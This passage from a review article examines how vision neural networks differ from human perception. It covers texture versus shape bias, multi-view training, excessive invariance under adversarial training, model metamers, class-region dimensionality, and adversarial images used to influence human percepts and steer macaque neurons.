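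In the same experiment, adding restyled pictures to the training barely reduced ResNet-50's reliance on texture. On flat images, 44% of its correct answers matched the texture after ordinary training, and 42% did after training on ordinary and restyled pictures together. One reason may be that Geirhos and colleagues made both their training and test pictures by style transfer, so their test was close to what the network had practised, while Cutler and colleagues made their images in another way. Cutler and colleagues also tested a network trained on a mixture, whereas the 81% shape bias came from training on restyled pictures alone.

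Further training on the new images had a much larger effect. Cutler and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained on 300 million pictures, which classified 62% of the shaded objects by shape. After one pass through retextured images, it classified more than 97% correctly, including flat outlines and unfamiliar viewpoints. When they adjusted only the final layer, it reached 97.7% on shaded images and 83.4% on flat ones. The network must already have extracted much of the information about shape but given it too little weight in its answers.

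Training and test images showed the same 100 objects, so the network may have scored highly by learning those particular outlines rather than learning to recognise shape in general. It also did better than people on flat images from unfamiliar viewpoints, which suggests that it solved the task differently from them.

### Training on several views

Most classifiers learn from unrelated single photographs, while people see each object from many sides as they move. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks whose training is closer to this experience. The networks receive several pictures of a scene, without object names, and learn to predict where the camera was and how far away each point is. VGGT, the most successful of them, is a transformer without built-in rules of geometry.

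In the test, two pictures show the same object from different viewpoints, and the task is to pick out a third that shows a different object. Some of the objects are chairs or cars, and others are invented shapes that nobody could recognise from memory. Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT without training it for this task. They relied on the confidence it already computes for each estimate of distance, which should be high when two pictures show the same object, because their parts correspond, and low when they show different objects. They fed in the pictures two at a time and chose the one that gave the lowest confidence when paired with the others.

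Scores are scaled so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect result gives 100%. VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, a large network trained on single images, scored 28.5%, which is equivalent to choosing correctly between three pictures about 52% of the time. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so its improvement over DINOv2 must come from the later layers and their training.

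The same problems were also difficult for both VGGT and people. People were right 63.0% of the time on the problems where VGGT's confidence differed least between the pictures, and 92.5% where it differed most. Problems that VGGT solved only in its later layers took people about a second longer than those it solved early. Bonnen and colleagues caution that the match in timing may reflect only how hard the problems are. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes them in a single pass.

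The result is good evidence that changing the task can achieve what training on larger collections of single photographs had not. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the task, because VGGT compared two pictures together, while DINOv2 processed each one separately. Three other multi-view networks performed worse than people, so training on several views is not enough by itself to match them. VGGT also received more exact information about distance during training than a person's two eyes provide.

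General-purpose models struggle with such comparisons. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) describes clinical vision tests that University of Auckland researchers gave to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models were excellent at recognising objects but poor at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. Newer versions may do better, but the contrast with VGGT suggests that training a model to name and describe things does not automatically teach it to compare their shapes.

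### Scale, training task or architecture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias towards texture comes from the design of convolutional networks that pass information in one direction only. On this view, more data or altered training images will not remove the bias, and networks need new components that relate distant parts of an image.

Changing the training images can strengthen a network's preference for shape. Hermann and colleagues did this in convolutional networks by changing crops and colours, and Lonnqvist and colleagues did it by adding fragmented pictures. Networks also do not seem to need feedback connections to link fragments. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, describes networks from Harvard's Kempner Institute that learned to link them in a single forward pass, most successfully when they trained on the gently curved lines that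 people detect most easily.

Kayyam's argument is stronger for the arrangement of parts. The networks that do best on visual anagrams are transformers, which can compare distant regions directly. But transformers have usually also been trained on far more data. In the experiment by Cutler and colleagues, the network least biased towards texture was a transformer that compares all parts of an image, and the most biased was a transformer that compares only nearby parts, but the first was also trained on around 300 times as many images. To tell whether the design or the data explains the difference, researchers would need to train both designs on the same images.

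Another difference from human vision is more likely to come from the architecture. After someone has watched steady movement in one direction, a stationary object appears slightly displaced in the opposite direction. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes a study in *Current Biology* in which Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and others at York University tested this illusion. People reported the shift, and recordings from a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects shifted in the same direction, but position signals in standard vision networks did not. A network that processes each image separately keeps no record of earlier images, so it must always respond to the same picture in the same way, however many images it was trained on. The networks were right about where the object was, though, so whether developers should want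 them to share the illusion depends on whether they are building a model of human vision or a reliable camera system.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticise such comparisons more broadly. They accept that networks classify photographs extremely well, which older psychological models could not do at all, but they object to treating good predictions of human behaviour or brain activity as evidence of a shared mechanism. If one system recognises cats by their fur and another by their outlines, the two will still give matching responses to ordinary photographs, because cats have both. They argue that researchers should instead change one property at a time, as psychologists do, and they list many experiments of this kind in which networks behaved unlike people.

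Other researchers replied in the same journal. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one trained network does not count against other networks. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos agreed that current networks were not adequate models of human object recognition but thought the criticism too pessimistic, because networks improve quickly.

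The result for VGGT supports that reply, because VGGT closed a gap in three-dimensional perception for which Bonnen and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues. It does not resolve the objection about mechanism. VGGT matched people's accuracy, and the same problems were hard for both, but VGGT and people could still be using different methods. A test of the kind that Bowers and colleagues recommend would alter one feature of the objects, such as their shading or the order of their parts, and check whether VGGT and people begin to make the same new mistakes.

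## Robust models and human categories

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly, but not for keeping its answer when a change makes the image show something else. A network can therefore resist every attack within its norm ball and still group images differently from people.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A network is excessively invariant when its answer stays the same even though an image has changed enough for a person to classify it differently. This is the reverse of an adversarial example. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others showed how extreme it can be in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They used a reversible network, which discards no information, so a program can work backwards from its final values to the exact image that produced them. The network chooses a class using only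 some of those values, the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had the same class scores as the first.

They blamed the standard training loss. Once a network can identify the training images from a few cues, using more cues barely lowers the loss, so the network can learn to ignore changes that matter to people.

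Adversarial training can force a network to keep its label for an image after a change that makes people read the image differently. Suppose that the digits 1 and 7 differ only in a bar across the top, which has brightness 0 in every 1 and brightness 1 in every 7, and that people read a 7 as soon as the bar is brighter than 0.2. A network that classifies these digits by the bar's brightness can put its threshold anywhere between 0 and 1 and make no mistakes on ordinary digits. If it must also withstand brightness changes of up to $\epsilon$, the threshold has to lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that range includes the human threshold of 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the threshold must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so if the bar has brightness 0.3, the network will classify the digit as a 1, although people read it as a 7.

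In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Jacobsen and others drew the general conclusion that if the norm ball around an image extends past the point where people would change their answer, a classifier that gives one answer throughout the ball must disagree with people on some images in it. They confirmed this on MNIST networks, including some with proofs of robustness, by altering digits within the norm ball until people read a different number. The networks often kept their original answers, as they had been trained or proven to do, and were therefore wrong.

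The distance between classes in the training data does not show which budgets are safe. In the example, the two digits differ by the full brightness range, but any budget above 0.2 forces an error. The safe budget also varies from image to image, and 8/255 is too large for some of the blurry CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people. A smaller budget makes the error avoidable but does not ensure that a network avoids it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a network could still put its threshold at 0.5, because nothing in its training shows where people put theirs.

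### Metamers

In colour science, metamers are lights that look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. Jenelle Feather and others applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded the values that a natural image or sound produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same values. If the network and people ignored the same differences, people should recognise the adjusted noise as easily as the original.

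People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but not most of those made from late layers, even though the network put these in the same class as the original. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, though people still recognised them less often than natural images. The improvement is consistent with the images that Ilyas and colleagues had made from noise in a similar way.

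Other networks also often failed to recognise these metamers. The share that people recognised correlated closely with the share that other networks recognised, so a large part of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Comparing two networks' answers on ordinary photographs would not reveal these differences.

### How far a class extends through image space

Metamers show that a network can put an unrecognisable image in the same class as a photograph. Anh Nguyen, then a PhD student at the University of Wyoming, and colleagues had earlier evolved abstract patterns and images like television static that networks classified as cheetahs, armadillos or motorcycles, according to Communications of the ACM. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, estimates how widely such images are spread and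 proposes that their spread explains adversarial examples.

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample this region, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of class $c$, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9, then start again from new noise.

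Two measures describe how the samples spread out. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix):

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the ratio falls to 3.6, because half the variance is now in one direction.

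The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the samples have a second distance more than $\mu$ times the first. In ten dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first for 39% of samples, compared with about seven samples in 100,000 when there are 100 dimensions. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so the high values in the table are lower bounds.

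| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The gap is larger for bigger photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. CLIP's values were similar, and no lower for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there.

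A simple geometric model connects dimension with vulnerability. Treat the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images, and let $R$ be the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big)^2$$

Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image must move the full difference. In the other $d$ directions combined, it starts about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre and must move only to the ellipsoid's edge. In a simulation with CIFAR-10's dimensions, the squared distance to the ellipsoid was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

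The pattern also held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and the search had to move farther from random noise to reach them. Searches from natural images covered slightly shorter distances, but the ranking of the networks was similar.

The samples looked more natural only where the dimension was low. For a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across classes, and every sample looked like noise. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even in the most robust networks, the directions in which samples varied most matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

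### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The evidence is correlational, since nobody reduced a network's dimension while keeping everything else the same. Adversarial training could have caused both the lower dimension and the greater shared structure in the images. When a network resists small changes to its input, a tiny adjustment to noise cannot make it confidently classify the result as a horse, so the search has to go farther and ends up with images that share more structure.

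Part of this relationship comes from the sampling method. With a fragile network, the search stops almost where it started, so the samples are nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the standard network. The measured dimension may therefore mainly reflect how far the search has to move. Strictly speaking, the class region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network whose output changes continuously, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

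The confidence threshold also favours the hypothesis. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are usually only 60 to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes many natural images for a standard network but only unusually clear examples for a robust one. Multiplying a robust network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge its region without changing its answers or its true robust accuracy. The ImageNet experiments used a threshold of 0.8, which is still above the usual confidence of robust networks. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of test images passes it.

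The geometric model supports less of the argument than it seems to. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the farthest that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image. The model also predicts little benefit from closing the remaining gap, since reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 would raise the squared distance from about 470 to 510, and the distance itself by only 4%. If low dimension makes human vision robust, some other feature of the regions, such as their shape or position, must matter too.

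Natural photographs are also an imperfect stand-in for human categories. People recognise drawings, silhouettes and noisy copies of photographs, so the set of images they would call a cat is much wider than the set of cat photographs. Researchers cannot use gradients to sample this wider set, because they cannot compute the gradient of a person's judgements. They could test the causal claim directly by adding a penalty for high dimension to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and measuring robust accuracy with an adaptive attack.

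### Attacks that influence people

If networks and people used completely different features, attacks on networks should affect people no more than random noise does. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people with attacks designed to transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They attacked ten networks at once and added a first layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the changes were visible, but someone with time to look would still see the same thing in the picture.

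Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition, neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. People chose the attacker's target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes).

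When a right answer was available, the attacks also caused more mistakes. Any added noise might do the same, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of noise the same but almost eliminated the effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the original patterns than with the inverted ones, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. Many participants did not show the effect. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the original patterns.

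Elsayed and colleagues do not claim that these pictures fool people who have unlimited time. They suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which need time to act, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that cannot be found using networks without feedback.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and others asked participants to compare two altered versions of a picture, with no time limit, and choose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This shows that people are sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use. It does not mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat, because forced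 choices can reveal a very slight bias.

*Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (2023), by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, compared small image changes designed with ordinary networks and with adversarially trained, or robust, networks. Those designed with ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers about what an image showed. Changes of the same overall size designed with robust networks often made people report another object, and the researchers could choose which one. Because people's answers changed along with the network's, these images are evidence that a robust network's gradients point towards features that matter to people.

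### Steering neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have tested the same idea on single recording sites in the brain. They record how a site responds to photographs, fit a weighted sum of a network's internal values to those responses, and use this model to design images that should raise or lower the site's activity. If the network uses the same features as the brain, the activity should change as planned.

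Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used an adversarially trained network to make nearly imperceptible changes to photographs. They showed these to three macaques and recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They often aimed to excite one site without affecting the others. At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones produced an average of 514. When the researchers targeted chosen combinations of sites, the intended effect was about two and a half times as large as the side effects. The network had predicted larger intended effects and smaller side effects, so its match with the brain was useful but incomplete.

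That experiment did not show whether adversarial training was responsible. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. Both predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to turn ten photographs into series of 11 images meant to raise a site's activity in even steps. In one monkey, the correlation between planned and measured activity averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. Each average covers only five sites, but the difference was large in both animals.

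They also made images for which one of the two networks predicted high activity and the other low. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded activity.

A larger experiment, reported in a conference abstract by Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*), used ten networks and recordings from five macaques. Images made with adversarially trained versions of a ResNet and a vision transformer steered neurons as planned, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These images emphasised shapes, while those made with other networks emphasised textures. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), this work addresses the problem that hundreds of models predict responses to photographs equally well, so prediction alone can't identify the best one. *Targeted perturbations reveal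 brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that image changes designed with robust models look meaningful and carry over to other models, whereas ordinary models depend on directions that do not carry over.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. To predict a response, the model multiplies an image's features $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the products. To control the response, it changes the image in the direction of $w$. Photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as fine detail. A wrong weight on fine detail therefore hardly affects predictions, but it does change the direction used for control.

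Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1, and ignores a fine pattern, which varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct weights are 1 and 0. A model with weights of 1 and 3 has a typical prediction error of only 0.03 on these photographs. But using the model to design an image that increases the response changes the fine pattern three times as much as the coarse one. A change of length 1 then increases the predicted response by 3.2 and the real response by 0.32.

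This theory fits the finding that unsuccessful models tend to add fine detail that has little effect on neurons. It also explains why some of these models can still predict which images made with another model will work, since those images contain less of the misleading detail. Adversarial training discourages large weights on features that a small change can reverse, so it should correct many of these errors. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere reported in 2026 that adversarial robustness also substantially improves predictions of activity across the human auditory cortex.

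### Images on which robust networks disagree

Most of these experiments make a limited change to a photograph, so they test whether a network and a brain share sensitivities near natural images. Two systems can share many sensitivities there and still place class boundaries differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences with controversial stimuli, images designed to make two models disagree.

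Tal Golan, one of the team, and others had used the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2020. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's judgements tended to match the robust network's. When two robust networks classified an image differently, people often could not recognise anything in it. Classifying a meaningless image with confidence is a failure, but it is little evidence of where a network draws the boundary between lions and race cars.

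To get images with recognisable objects, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They did not change pixels directly. They searched over the generator's inputs for an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the first network's probability for class $A$ and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the second network's probability for a different class $B$. The search tried a group of inputs, moved towards the most successful ones and repeated. It needed no gradients from the networks, so gradient masking could not mislead it.

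The experiment used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which made six pairs. With eight classes, there were 56 ways to assign different classes to the two networks in a pair. Three images for each assignment in each pair gave 1,008 images. Sixty people took part. Each image was judged by ten of them, who chose between the two classes and rated their confidence.

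Each network's answers matched people's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed for pairs that included that network. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to answer consistently.

The figure of about 50% is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because it largely results from how the images were chosen. On each image, the two networks give opposite answers and the person must choose one, so exactly one network agrees with the person. The two networks' scores on their shared images therefore add up to 100%. Each of the four networks appears in three pairs, so their four scores must average about 50%, whichever networks the researchers use. Even four networks that matched people on almost every ordinary photograph would still average about 50% on the few images that divided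 them.

The same arithmetic applies to any subset of the images. The networks also scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on images where all ten participants agreed. This rules out human uncertainty as the cause but gives no further information about the networks' average quality.

The experiment could have revealed a difference between the four networks. In simulations where one network's preferences matched the average person's, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. No real network stood out in this way. When Reznik and colleagues also accounted for how strongly each network and each person preferred an answer, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people, and the transformers showed no reliable match.

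A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which had played no part in making or choosing the images, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. The original four also did better, at 64.6 to 72.0%, on images designed for pairs that did not include them. Part of the mismatch is therefore specific to the network under attack, as with metamers, but the 17 networks that were not attacked directly still averaged 14 percentage points below the agreement between people.

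That gap still comes from unusual images, which Reznik and colleagues selected because robust networks disagreed about them. The 17 additional networks had similar training, so they were likely to have difficulty with the same images. Any two of the 17 agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person. Nobody selected the images to divide people. A set chosen that way might make people look inconsistent too, but researchers have no practical way to run such a search against an individual brain.

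The 17 networks' accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack ranged from 42% to 64% and did not correlate significantly with their agreement with people, although a comparison of 17 networks could easily miss a moderate correlation. The samples from class regions, however, became more recognisable as robustness increased. The CIFAR-10 networks behind those samples ranged from no robustness to more than 70% robust accuracy, so both results could be right if the first gains in robustness matter most. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks on their images, so their results do not show whether adversarial training helped at all.

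They attribute the mismatch to the training objective, which covers only the norm balls around the training images. The generated images lie outside those balls, where the objective provides no information about where people would draw the line between classes. A generative classifier has more information there because it also learns what the images of each class look like. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wholly or partly generative classifiers predicted people's judgements better than purely discriminative ones. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether generative classifiers would also draw more human-like boundaries on ImageNet.
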